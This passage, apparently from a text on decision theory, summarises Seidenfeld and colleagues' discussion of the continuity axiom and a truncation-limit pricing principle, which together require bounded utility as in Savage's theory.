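Seidenfeld and colleagues consider two principles that would exclude these cases. The continuity axiom rules out infinite values but permits the surplus. The other principle requires the price of a gamble to be the limit of the prices of its truncated versions. This rules out the surplus but permits infinite values. Together, the two principles require utility to be bounded, as it is in Leonard Savage's theory once he allows acts with infinitely many outcomes. Seidenfeld and colleagues would like a theory between Savage's and de Finetti's, but they are not fully satisfied with the one they sketch.
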